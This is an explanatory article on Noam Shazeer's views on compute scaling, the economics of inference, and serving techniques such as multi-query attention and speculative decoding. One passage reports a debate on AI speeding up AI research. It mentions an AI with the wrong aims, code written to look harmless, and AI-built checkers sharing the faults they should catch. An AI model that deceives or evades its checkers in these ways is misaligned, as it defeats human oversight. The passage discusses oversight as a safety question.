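# Noam Shazeer's views on scaling, compute and inference-time compute

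## Who Noam Shazeer is and where he has stated his views

Noam Shazeer, born in 1976, is an American computer scientist who co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. He spent most of his career at Google and moved to OpenAI in June 2026. He thinks AI systems get better mainly because people put more computing power into them, and that nobody has yet found the point where this stops working. He also thinks developers should use much more computation on each answer, because running a trained model costs very little compared with what its answers are worth to the user.

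### Career

Shazeer joined Google at the end of 2000 from graduate school at Berkeley. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a joint interview with Google's chief scientist, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had planned to stay only until he had earned enough money to work on AI by himself. One of his early projects was a spelling corrector that ran on a single machine, and he now counts it as language modelling.

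After a few years away, he returned to Google in 2012 to join Google Brain, its neural network research group. He had never worked with neural networks. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview from his time at Google, he says he wasted much of his first years there on ideas that could never have worked because they used the hardware badly. Chips had become very fast at arithmetic but were still slow at moving data. A chip running the language networks of the day could spend 99 percent of its time fetching numbers from memory unless it handled many examples at once. His interest in computing power began in this period, and he approaches it as an engineer, counting operations and the resources they use.

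The transformer, which Shazeer and seven colleagues published in 2017, suited the chips much better than older networks did. Older networks read a text one word at a time, but a transformer in training processes every position at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. Shazeer joined the project after he overheard colleagues talking about it and offered to help. A year earlier he had worked on the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes any given piece of text.

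In 2021 he left Google with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, to found Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented or borrowed personalities. The usual explanation, which Quartz (2026) repeats, is that Google would not push ahead with a chatbot the two men had championed. Shazeer gives a further reason in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He says he knew many ways to improve language models through better design, but "the biggest thing is just scale". To get a billion dollars for a model instead of a million, he says, somebody had to show a clearly valuable use for it. Character.AI was supposed to be that use, so it was partly a way to justify more computing power.

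Google rehired him in August 2024, in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion, and made him a co-lead of Gemini, its main family of AI models. On 17 June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, Reuters). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, welcomed him in a post as head of architecture research, meaning research on the overall design of models. Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) quotes the post in Chinese.

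### How a language model works, and how much arithmetic it takes

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a word. Shazeer used the example "the fat cat sat on the" in the No Priors podcast episode *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023). With made-up figures, a model might give "mat" 40 percent, "sofa" 10 percent and "floor" 8 percent, and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the simplest arrangement, a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the model.

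The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. These start out random, so at first the model is no more likely to predict "mat" than "carburettor". During training, a program feeds the model real text, looks at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the next word was "mat" and the model had given it a probability of 0.4, the error is 0.92; at 0.8, it would be 0.22. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, reduces the average error over an enormous quantity of text. Running the model afterwards to produce output is called inference.

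A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic. For each token, a typical parameter multiplies one number, and the product goes into a running sum. Counting a single multiplication or addition as one operation, that makes two operations per parameter. Training needs those two and about four more, because the program then has to work backwards through the model, once to find how each parameter contributed to the error and once to pass the error back to the previous layer. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

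- inference takes about 2 × *N* operations per token;
- training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations in total.

The rule can be checked against OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. It gives 350 billion operations for each token in use and roughly 3.2 × 10²³ for the whole training. Shazeer quoted figures of about 300 billion and 3 × 10²³ to The Batch. He also uses the factor of six in his own calculations in *Hot Chips Keynote* (Shazeer, 2025), a set of slides that includes part of a 2018 talk. Dividing the training formula by the inference formula gives 3 × *D*, so serving a model has taken as much arithmetic as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on.

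The rule is rough. It leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute when texts are very long. In a mixture of experts, the rule applies only to the parameters used for a given token. Any price based only on the number of operations also assumes that the hardware is kept busy. Shazeer pointed out to Patel that a transformer in training can do this by processing all the positions of a text as one batch, but not when it produces one token at a time. Generation therefore needs another way to keep the hardware busy.

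### Why he calls language modelling the best problem

Shazeer has described language modelling in almost the same words for years. He told The Batch it was "the perfect research problem", called it the "best problem ever" on No Priors, and used the second phrase again as a heading in the 2025 slides.

The problem is attractive partly because it takes one line to state: give a probability distribution for the next token. Researchers can compare two models that use the same tokens by their average error on the same unseen text, without needing judges or disputing what counts as a good answer.

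The training data are also abundant. A model learns to predict each next token, and the document already contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything. Shazeer told Patel that the web holds trillions of training examples, and Dean added that the right answer comes with the text. Shazeer also thinks text is unusually good training material. He told The Batch that a picture may be worth a thousand words but takes a million times as much data, which makes language a thousand times denser. That figure comes from a proverb and isn't a reliable estimate. The underlying point is that people have already condensed their thinking when they write, so a model may learn more from a given amount of computation on text than on images.

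His third reason, the most important to his argument, is that language modelling is "AI complete". The term comes from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would yield a method for solving all the others. To predict well what follows "The product of 4,817 and 392 is", a model needs arithmetic. It needs medicine to continue a list of a patient's symptoms, and mathematics to continue the statement of a theorem with its proof. People write about nearly everything, so a model that did a great job of prediction could, as he told Patel, "pretty much do anything".

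That argument assumes perfect prediction, which no model will reach because much of text is unpredictable. The practical question is what a model learns as its predictions improve. It can greatly reduce its average error by learning spelling, style and common facts but still fail at multiplication, because arithmetic is a tiny part of what people write. Only experiments can show whether a model also gains rarer skills as its average error falls, since this doesn't follow from the definition of the problem.

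Predicting what people write is also different from being right. Shazeer told No Priors that he wanted to ask a model how to cure cancer and have it invent a solution, but in human-written text, the most likely continuation of that question is not an undiscovered cure. Developers work on this problem with further training after pre-training, in which a model is rewarded for correct or useful answers even if they are not the most likely ones. The completeness argument therefore gives good reason to think that next-token prediction has no low ceiling, but much less reason to think that prediction alone is enough.

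### Where he has said it

Shazeer's remarks on computing power are scattered across slides and interviews that vary considerably in quality. Besides those already named, he appeared on 20VC, a podcast for investors, and its host describes the episode in *Spending $2M to Train a Single AI Model* (Harry, 2023).

| Date | Source | His job at the time | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Talk, reshown in Shazeer | Google researcher | Slides |
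| 2020 or 2021 | The Batch | Google researcher | Written questions and answers |
| April 2023 | No Priors | Head of Character.AI | Rough transcript |
| August 2023 | Harry | Head of Character.AI | List of topics |
| September 2023 | Shazeer and Wang | Head of Character.AI | Edited transcript |
| Probably December 2024 | Patel | Gemini co-lead | Edited transcript, joint with Jeff Dean |
| August 2025 | Shazeer | Gemini co-lead | Slides |

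The 2018 slides matter most for the history, because they show that he argued for far bigger computers before GPT-3 and four years before ChatGPT. The copy used here is the one he chose to show again in August 2025 at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, where he followed it with a slide reading "I Told You So". The slides are good evidence of what he argued in 2018, but weak evidence of how often he is right, because speakers rarely bring back forecasts that failed. They contain his calculations but not the accompanying talk.

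The Batch interview is undated, but it mentions GPT-3 and Shazeer was still at Google, so it dates from 2020 or 2021. The No Priors transcript appears to come from speech-recognition software, since it omits the speakers' names and turns "asymptote" into "Asim tote", so any single word in it is weak evidence. The 20VC page lists questions, including whether model size or data size matters more, but none of his answers. In the a16z interview, Sarah Wang put her opening questions to both Shazeer and a Character.AI chatbot imitating him. The transcript prints one answer to each question under his name. These answers are apparently his own, since she later asks him to grade the chatbot.

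The interview with Patel is the fullest source on inference-time compute, the computation spent on producing an answer. The Dwarkesh Podcast released it on 12 February 2025, but it appears to have been recorded in December 2024, because Dean says the NeurIPS research conference was "last week" and Google's Deep Research tool was about a week old. Shazeer and Dean finish each other's sentences, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. For instance, the image of a dial that gives better answers for more computation is Dean's. A later conversation with Jack Rae, another Gemini researcher, is harder to use because the machine-made summary on TubeGraph mixes his views with Shazeer's.

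News and web searches, which were not exhaustive, found no substantial remark by Shazeer on computing power from his time at OpenAI. His announcement thanked his colleagues and did not mention the subject. His latest known views are therefore the ones he held at Google.

### His interests in the matter

Shazeer has a stake in people believing him. At every date in the table he worked for a company that sold AI or needed money for computers, and in 2023 he was running Character.AI, which had just raised $150 million. His interviewers that year included Elad Gil, a host of No Priors who had put his own money into the company, and Wang, whose firm had also invested. At Hot Chips he opened with "Thank you for the supercomputers!" and told the people who build them that language models would benefit from more arithmetic per dollar. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s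 efforts*, Kahn (2026) presumes that the 2024 deal earned Shazeer hundreds of millions of dollars and expects an OpenAI share listing to be worth far more to him. But Kahn doubts that money explains the move, and Shazeer had given no public reason for it.

His financial stake should matter little when judging claims he backs with calculations, since anyone can look up the price of a chip or the size of a model and redo them. It should matter more for forecasts he gives without calculations, as when he told Patel that letting models "think harder" at inference was "just going to be an explosion". He was arguing for supercomputers in 2018, three years before he had a start-up to finance, which counts somewhat in his favour. But his employer was already renting out its own AI chips by the hour, and one of the 2018 slides quotes the price.

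## Why he thinks scale drives capability

In 2018 most researchers kept their language models small. In a talk that year, Shazeer listed the reasons as generalisation (coping with unfamiliar text), speed and memory. Under the heading "Something is wrong with you", he answered that the training set was too small, the computer was too slow, and the researcher did not have Mesh-TensorFlow, his team's software for spreading one model over many chips.

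### The calculation behind the supercomputer

A bigger model needs more operations for every token. Shazeer assumed that it also needs more text, or "more training to fill brain". If the number of tokens grows in step with the number of parameters, a model twice the size costs four times as much to train. He worked out two cases, at six operations per parameter per token:

- A billion parameters and a billion tokens take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Finishing in a day requires about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one rented unit of Google's AI hardware could supply for $1.35 an hour.
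- A hundred billion of each take 6 × 10²² operations. Finishing in a week requires about 10¹⁷ a second, or a thousand such units.

His next slide read "So build a supercomputer". At the same hourly price, the thousand units would have cost about $230,000 for the week if no time was lost waiting for data. He was roughly right about the scale of the coming models. GPT-3 appeared two years later with 1.75 times as many parameters as his larger case, and its training took about five times as many operations.

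But his ratio of one token per parameter was much too low. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, which keeps Shazeer's square law. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb from their work as about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a hundred billion parameters would then need two trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twenty times his figure. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute. Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

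Shazeer showed two pieces of generated text to illustrate the effect of model size. His team had trained transformers on Wikipedia without its article on Abraham Lincoln, then had them write one from the title. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic" who taught at the University of Michigan. The model with 5 billion described him as a lawyer who sat in the Illinois legislature, served one term in Congress and was president from March 1861 until his assassination in April 1865. It also wrongly gave his birthplace as Newark, called him the 19th president instead of the 16th, and dated his death a month before the assassination. Shazeer labelled the samples "mildly cherry-picked".

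*Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence. They trained models of seven sizes on Wikipedia and measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely options. Perplexity fell with each increase in size, from 8.74 at 0.14 billion parameters to 6.01 at 4.9 billion. In English-to-German translation, where they had less training text, the largest of six models did worse than the middle-sized ones, so size helped only when there was enough text to train on.

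The usual way to train on many chips gives each chip a full copy of the model and a share of the batch, which fails once the model outgrows one chip's memory. Mesh-TensorFlow also lets a programmer split the model's layers across chips. Each chip calculates with its slice, and the chips then add their partial results over the network. This exchange is slow, so slicing the layers too thinly wastes time. If the programmer arranges the chips in a grid and splits the batch along one dimension and the layers along the other, doubling both the batch and the layer size allows four times as many chips at the same efficiency. On 512 processor cores, the largest models ran at just over half the hardware's peak speed, or 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about a seventeenth of what Shazeer's larger case required.

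### Cheap arithmetic and expensive data movement

Shazeer told Patel that deep learning took off roughly because chips had become so much faster at arithmetic than at moving data. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each with *N* rows and *N* columns, takes about 2 × *N*³ operations, but only 3 × *N*² numbers have to move, since two grids go in and one comes out. With *N* = 10 the chip does about 7 operations for each number it moves, and with *N* = 1,000 it does about 670. Large matrices therefore let a chip do far more arithmetic for each slow memory transfer. Shazeer thought chip designers had left most of this opportunity unused by putting few arithmetic units on a chip, and his advice was "Fill the thing up with arithmetic units!"

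His case for scale therefore depends partly on the kinds of chips people can make. Patel asked what AI would look like if memory had become cheap and arithmetic had not. Dean expected many more lookups into very large memories, and Shazeer thought AI might look more like it did 20 years earlier.

Scaling requires spending on memory as well as arithmetic. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Do LLMs Want from Hardware* (2025), a commentary on the Hot Chips talk, points out that AI chips would run short of data without high-bandwidth memory, which costs about ten times as much per bit as ordinary memory. In the talk, Shazeer asked for more memory capacity, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth as well as more operations. According to ServeTheHome's *Thank You For the Supercomputers* (2025), he told the same audience that training on 32 graphics chips had been a big deal in 2015, whereas a developer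 might now use hundreds of thousands.

### How quickly the returns fall

In his 2025 slides, Shazeer lists things that help language models, including computation, parameters, depth and training examples, and predicts "Logarithmic? gains from each of" them. The question mark is his. If gains are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same amount of improvement. Published scaling laws are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error that training can still remove by the same *fraction*.

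In the table, both start at an error of 1 and fall by the same amount in the first step. The power law has an exponent of 0.1, so every tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. This exponent is realistic, since Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 for small transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

| Compute | Removable error, logarithmic | Removable error, power law |
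|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | below zero | 0.32 |

A logarithmic law for error must eventually fail because error cannot go below zero, while a power law can continue indefinitely. A logarithmic law is more plausible for test scores or usefulness, and Shazeer described one when he guessed to Patel that each doubling of spending adds some IQ points.

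Under either law, each extra dollar spent on compute brings less improvement than the one before. The first tenfold increase in the table takes 9 extra units of compute, the second 90 and the third 900. Under the logarithmic law, each increase brings the same improvement, so the improvement per dollar falls by a factor of ten each time, and under the power law it falls slightly faster. The Wikipedia results from 2018 look more like the power law. The error, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.13 per doubling of size among the smallest models but only 0.04 among the largest, perhaps partly because all of them were trained on the same text. Returns can diminish without reaching a wall, and Shazeer's position requires only that there is no wall and a reason to think the later gains are worth the money.

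### Scale against better methods

Shazeer said on No Priors in 2023 that he expected better training algorithms, model designs and chips to bring "factors of two", and money and scale to bring factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. Ten factors of two multiply to about a thousand, so many smaller improvements together could match the gains he expected from scale. He gave a small example that year, telling Wang that Character.AI's model had cost about $2 million to train in 2022 and could probably be repeated for $500,000. He did not say how much of that fourfold saving came from better methods rather than cheaper hardware.

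Dean disagreed about how much scale contributed when the two men spoke to Patel. He said that improvements between generations of Gemini came partly from hardware and scale, but "equally and perhaps even more so" from algorithms, model design and the mix of training data. His view is hard to dismiss because he was helping to lead the same models.

Recent measurements suggest that the two men's claims are hard to separate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer and retrained it. Most of the changes had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that process text word by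 word, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gave a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and Hoffmann's rebalancing of text and parameters, both of which become more valuable with scale.

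So the largest improvement in method was Shazeer's own transformer, and it mainly helped people with a lot of compute. For small compute budgets, the gain over the decade was closer to 20 times, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. These numbers are uncertain because the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs could shrink it. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same kind of dependence on compute in published results and judged it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that the causation could run the other way, and that researchers may have developed methods that suit large computers because their computers kept growing. In that case, a halt in computing growth might redirect research instead of stopping it.

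Another experiment comes closer to Shazeer's ratio. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Newer designs cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, or about two halvings in six years. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the compute used for notable models would rise almost 5,000-fold in the same time. But newer text collections cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and Shazeer did not include data in the list of improvements he gave No Priors. Patel and Han also think efficiency is the wrong measure of model research, which they think mattered mostly because it kept ever larger training runs from breaking down.

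### Whether the text will run out

In 2018 Shazeer could cite trillions of words on the web as training data. By 2023 interviewers were asking him what happens once models have been trained on all of them. He replied that roughly ten billion people each produce perhaps 10,000 words a day, and that many of them would soon be talking to AI systems. That makes 10¹⁴ words a day, though most are never recorded and many are small talk. He added that the need for data grows only with the square root of compute. This follows from his square law, since a hundred times the compute can train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. He also thought AI could generate some of the text.

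Shazeer told Patel there had to be a way to get more from the same text, for instance by having a model learn it "forwards and backwards". He said that a person has seen only about a billion tokens, and that chess programs improve by playing themselves, given only the rules. Dean suggested going over the world's text a hundred times while randomly switching off parts of the network so that it doesn't simply memorise the text.

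The chess example works because the rules determine who won. Proof checkers and tests do something similar for mathematics and programming, but most writing has no comparable check. Patel and Han report that training for dozens of passes over a small, carefully filtered collection of text gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Tramel (2026) argues that mixtures of experts, the design Shazeer favours for adding parameters with little extra computation, need even more text than ordinary models and suffer more from repetition after about two passes. Generated text may make up the shortfall. Developers use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works and call this a crucial open question.

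Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, went further in November 2025. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". The field was therefore returning to research, "just with big computers". He later clarified that current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

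Sutskever and Shazeer disagree less than this suggests. Shazeer had told Wang that more breakthroughs would come, and Sutskever still wants large computers. They differ most clearly on what another hundredfold increase in scale would achieve, and progress since then hasn't settled that question. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pre-training. It uses a lot of compute, which fits Shazeer's broad claim, but it is a different method from pre-training, and Sutskever was unsure whether to call it scaling at all.

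### Compute as a source of ideas

Shazeer thinks that computing power also helps people find better methods. He told Patel that an idea that seems certain to work has about a 2 percent chance of working if its inventor is brilliant, so researchers should try a hundred, a thousand or a million ideas. If the ideas are independent, a hundred attempts at 2 percent give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. He said a leading laboratory probably has a million times the compute used to train the original transformer. Each idea's chance won't stay at 2 percent over a million attempts, however, because later ideas will hardly be as good as the first.

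Dean proposed testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and enlarging the promising ones. The small tests alone would use as much compute as a hundred full-sized runs. Shazeer was cautious about the later stages. He said that improvements that work separately fail to work together about half the time, and that experiments at the largest scale remain "N = 1", a single run that clever people stare at to work out what happened.

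The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also make the screening harder. If the best methods show most of their advantage only at large scale, small tests will undervalue them, and a method that looks worse in a small test might win in a large one. A laboratory would then need large experiments to discover its best ideas as well as to use them. That strengthens Shazeer's case for compute, but it gives him less reason to hope that a million small experiments will produce breakthroughs.

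### Acceleration, and models that check models

Patel asked whether AI systems that improve AI research could set off an explosion of capability. Shazeer answered, "Quite possibly." Asked about computing demand in 2030, he said that artificial engineers would almost certainly make the world economy a hundred times larger. For that to happen by 2030, the economy would have to more than double every year. Dean was not sure he completely agreed. He had pointed out earlier that making an advanced chip takes three to five months, however fast the design work goes.

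In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that AI would substantially speed up AI research. METR has since studied the question at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Patel had described a loop in which the time between generations shrinks from two years to six months, then three months, then one. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explains that faster coding alone may not produce such a loop because the other steps of research become the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding only doubles the pace. Shazeer's one-off experiments at the largest scale are one such bottleneck.

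Patel also worried about an AI with the wrong aims emerging from such a loop. Shazeer hoped that models could check other models, since analysing text seems easier than generating it, and even people find it "easier to recognize something than to generate it". This is plausible for a proof or a program with good tests, but much less certain for a research plan whose harm shows up months later or for code written to look harmless. Patel objected that AI systems would eventually train the checkers too, or write much of their code. A checker could then share the faults it is supposed to find, even if checking is easy.

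Dean answered him that AI could explore research ideas, but a person would look at the results and decide which changes went into the core system. He also hoped that automated search would test ideas a hundred times faster, with researchers "gently steering". The people making those decisions would have to judge far more results than they do now, and would probably need models to help them.

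## Why he says answers are cheap and more compute should go into each

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Shazeer thinks inference is so cheap that developers should put more computation into each answer.

### The price argument

Shazeer told Patel that one operation costs about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. A giant model might use a trillion operations per token, which he said was more than most people were using, and at that rate a dollar buys a million tokens. A dollar spent on a paperback buys about 10,000, so talking to a language model is 100 times cheaper than reading a paperback. He put it at 10,000 times cheaper than talking to a customer support agent, and at least a million times cheaper than hiring a software engineer or talking to a doctor or lawyer. If more computation makes the model smarter, a lot can be added before the price matters.

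In 2023 he had reached a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. He told Wang that Nvidia would soon have built two million H100s, then its leading AI chip. Each does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they could do 2 × 10²¹, or 250 billion for each of eight billion people. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce about a word a second for everyone on Earth. That is 108,000 tokens per person per day, roughly the length of a $10 paperback at his rate.

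The calculation assumes that every chip runs at full speed all the time and that none is used for training. At a tenth of full speed, each person would still get about 10,800 tokens a day, close to the 10,000 words he thinks a person produces, so his claim holds for ordinary conversation even if the estimate is much too high.

### What an operation costs in 2026

H100 rental prices can be used to check Shazeer's claim that answers are cheap. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that figure for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, but does not name the indexes they come from. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 needs 1,000 seconds for a million tokens of Shazeer's giant model. At a given rental price, the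 cost depends on how much of the chip's speed the developer uses.

| Share of peak speed used | At $2.35 an hour | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.65 | $0.76 | $0.98 |
| 40% | $1.63 | $1.90 | $2.45 |
| 10% | $6.53 | $7.61 | $9.81 |
| 1% | $65 | $76 | $98 |

Shazeer's figure of a dollar per million tokens is about right for a chip that is nearly always busy. The price of an operation has fallen less than one might expect since 2018. The hardware price on his slide from that year works out at nearly 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation. Renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour is only about five times cheaper per operation, although newer chips do better.

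Customers pay more than this cost because the price also has to cover research, training, staff and chips that sit idle outside busy hours. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million output tokens and $1.25 per million input tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't work out the margin. The eightfold price difference is consistent with how the hardware performs, since it processes a prompt far more efficiently than it generates a reply.

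### From tokens to finished work

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* blends many providers' prices into one daily rate per million tokens. The rate is useful for comparing months, but a customer wants a finished task, and the number of tokens in a task has grown enormously.

An agent, which works through a task in many steps, can process far more tokens than its final record contains. Suppose it takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each one. The final record has 100,000 tokens, but if the model rereads the whole record at every step, it processes 2.55 million in total. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids much of this computation, but the agent may still have to start again when an approach fails.

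Shazeer's largest ratio, that a model is a million times cheaper than a software engineer, is weaker if we count the tokens a model uses before it delivers an answer. The ratio implies that the engineer delivers one token per dollar. At $100 an hour, that is 800 tokens in an eight-hour day, or perhaps 80 lines of code, which is believable for finished work. But the engineer spends most of the day reading, thinking and testing, and a model has to use tokens for those things too. If it uses 1,000 tokens for each one it delivers, it is only a thousand times cheaper.

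The price of a whole task gives a fairer comparison than the price of a token. Suppose a model solves a research calculation for $3, including reasoning and failed attempts, and an expert paid $1,000 for an eight-hour day would need the whole day. The model is then about 330 times cheaper, which is far short of a million but still a very large saving. If the expert has to spend two hours checking the answer, however, the total rises to $253, and using the model is only about four times cheaper.

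### Why generation wastes arithmetic

A chip can process a whole prompt at once, as it does with a text in training, but it generates the reply one token at a time. For every new token, it fetches the model's parameters from memory and does a little arithmetic with each. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives a figure of about two operations per byte fetched.

The chip's memory speed determines how inefficient it is to serve one user at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that an H100 has five stacks of memory, of a type that delivers up to 819 billion bytes a second per stack. The total is about 4 × 10¹² bytes a second, enough for 8 × 10¹² operations, or less than 1 percent of what the chip can do. Serving one user at a time would therefore fall below the bottom row of the table, at roughly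 $90 per million tokens or more, which is about the cost of the paperback.

The usual solution is to serve many users in one batch. With 100 requests in the batch, the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it 100 times. But the attention step creates a second kind of memory traffic, which remains. To avoid repeating work in that step, the program stores a key and a value for each earlier token at every layer. It compares the new token's query with the keys to decide how much weight to give each value. Shazeer told Patel that the stored keys and values might take a kilobyte or a megabyte per token. At a megabyte, a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes, and the chip must fetch all of it for every new token.

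Each conversation has its own keys and values, so users cannot share them the way they share the parameters. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory speed limits attention during generation at any batch size.

### Multi-query attention

Shazeer had worked on this problem well before chatbots became popular. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated how much memory traffic generation causes for each operation. For a text of *n* tokens, a model that represents each token by *d* numbers, and a batch of *b* texts, the ratio is roughly

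*n*/*d* + 1/*b*.

Chips can be about a hundred times faster at arithmetic than at fetching data, so the ratio of memory access to arithmetic has to be very small to keep them busy. A larger batch reduces the 1/*b* term but not the *n*/*d* term, which comes from the keys and values and grows with the length of the text.

A transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Ordinarily each head has its own queries, keys and values. In multi-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads share one set of keys and values. This divides the troublesome *n/d* term by *h*, the number of heads. In his translation test, *n* was 128, *d* was 1,024 and *h* was 8, so the term fell from 1/8 to 1/64.

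The time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Training speed hardly changed, because training does not have this bottleneck. The model's error on unseen text rose slightly, from 1.424 to 1.439. Using fewer or smaller heads instead raised the error to 1.480 or higher, even though Shazeer enlarged other layers to keep the number of parameters equal. The models had only 211 million parameters and the texts were short, so the test did not show how well the method would work in large chatbots. *GQA* (2023) later offered a compromise in which groups of heads share keys and values. Using eight groups instead of one slows generation only modestly.

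Character.AI used the full version when Shazeer ran it. Park (2024), in *Character.AI*, reproduces the company's description of its system, which then handled more than 20,000 requests a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. The engineers combined several measures:

- All attention layers used multi-query attention, which made the store eight times smaller than the grouped version common in open models.
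- Only one layer in six looked at the whole conversation, and the others saw just the last 1,024 tokens.
- Neighbouring layers shared keys and values, for a further saving of two to three times.
- The servers kept keys and values between messages. This mattered because the average message followed 180 earlier ones, and the system could reuse stored results 95 percent of the time.

The company reported that the first three made the store more than 20 times smaller without loss of quality, and that its serving costs had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022. The factor of 33 depends on how inefficient the system was at the start. *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention* gives the design some outside support. It tested a similar design, with short attention windows and sharing across layers, and found that it saved memory and time without hurting performance on short or long texts.

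### Letting a small model draft

Speculative decoding addresses the other half of the problem, the need to fetch every parameter for a single token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass. In the example Dean gave Patel, the small model drafts four tokens. If the first three pass the large model's check, the program keeps them and moves on. Shazeer added that the large model serves as a verifier.

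*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed how to do this without changing what the large model would write. Suppose the small model gives "mat" a probability of 50 percent and drafts it, and the large model gives it 40 percent. The program keeps the word with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. If the large model rates a word at least as highly as the small one did, the program always keeps it. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the words that the small model rated lower than the large one did. Each word is then exactly as likely to appear as it would be without the draft. In their test, an 11-billion-parameter model ran two to three times faster.

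The method does extra arithmetic, some of it on words that the program throws away, to make fewer trips to memory. This is worthwhile only while arithmetic is cheaper than memory access, and the gap is widening. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The fast memory in AI chips also became about 35 percent more expensive per unit of capacity and bandwidth between 2023 and 2025.

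Shazeer's argument starts from the price of an operation, and he wanted chip designers to fill their chips with arithmetic units. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* argues that many buyers need a chip with less arithmetic and more memory, which complicates his reasoning. He had anticipated part of this objection when he told Patel that inference might need its own hardware and algorithms.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

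The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to let the model reason at length before it answers. It can split a problem into steps, detect a mistake and try another approach, using everything it has written so far as input.

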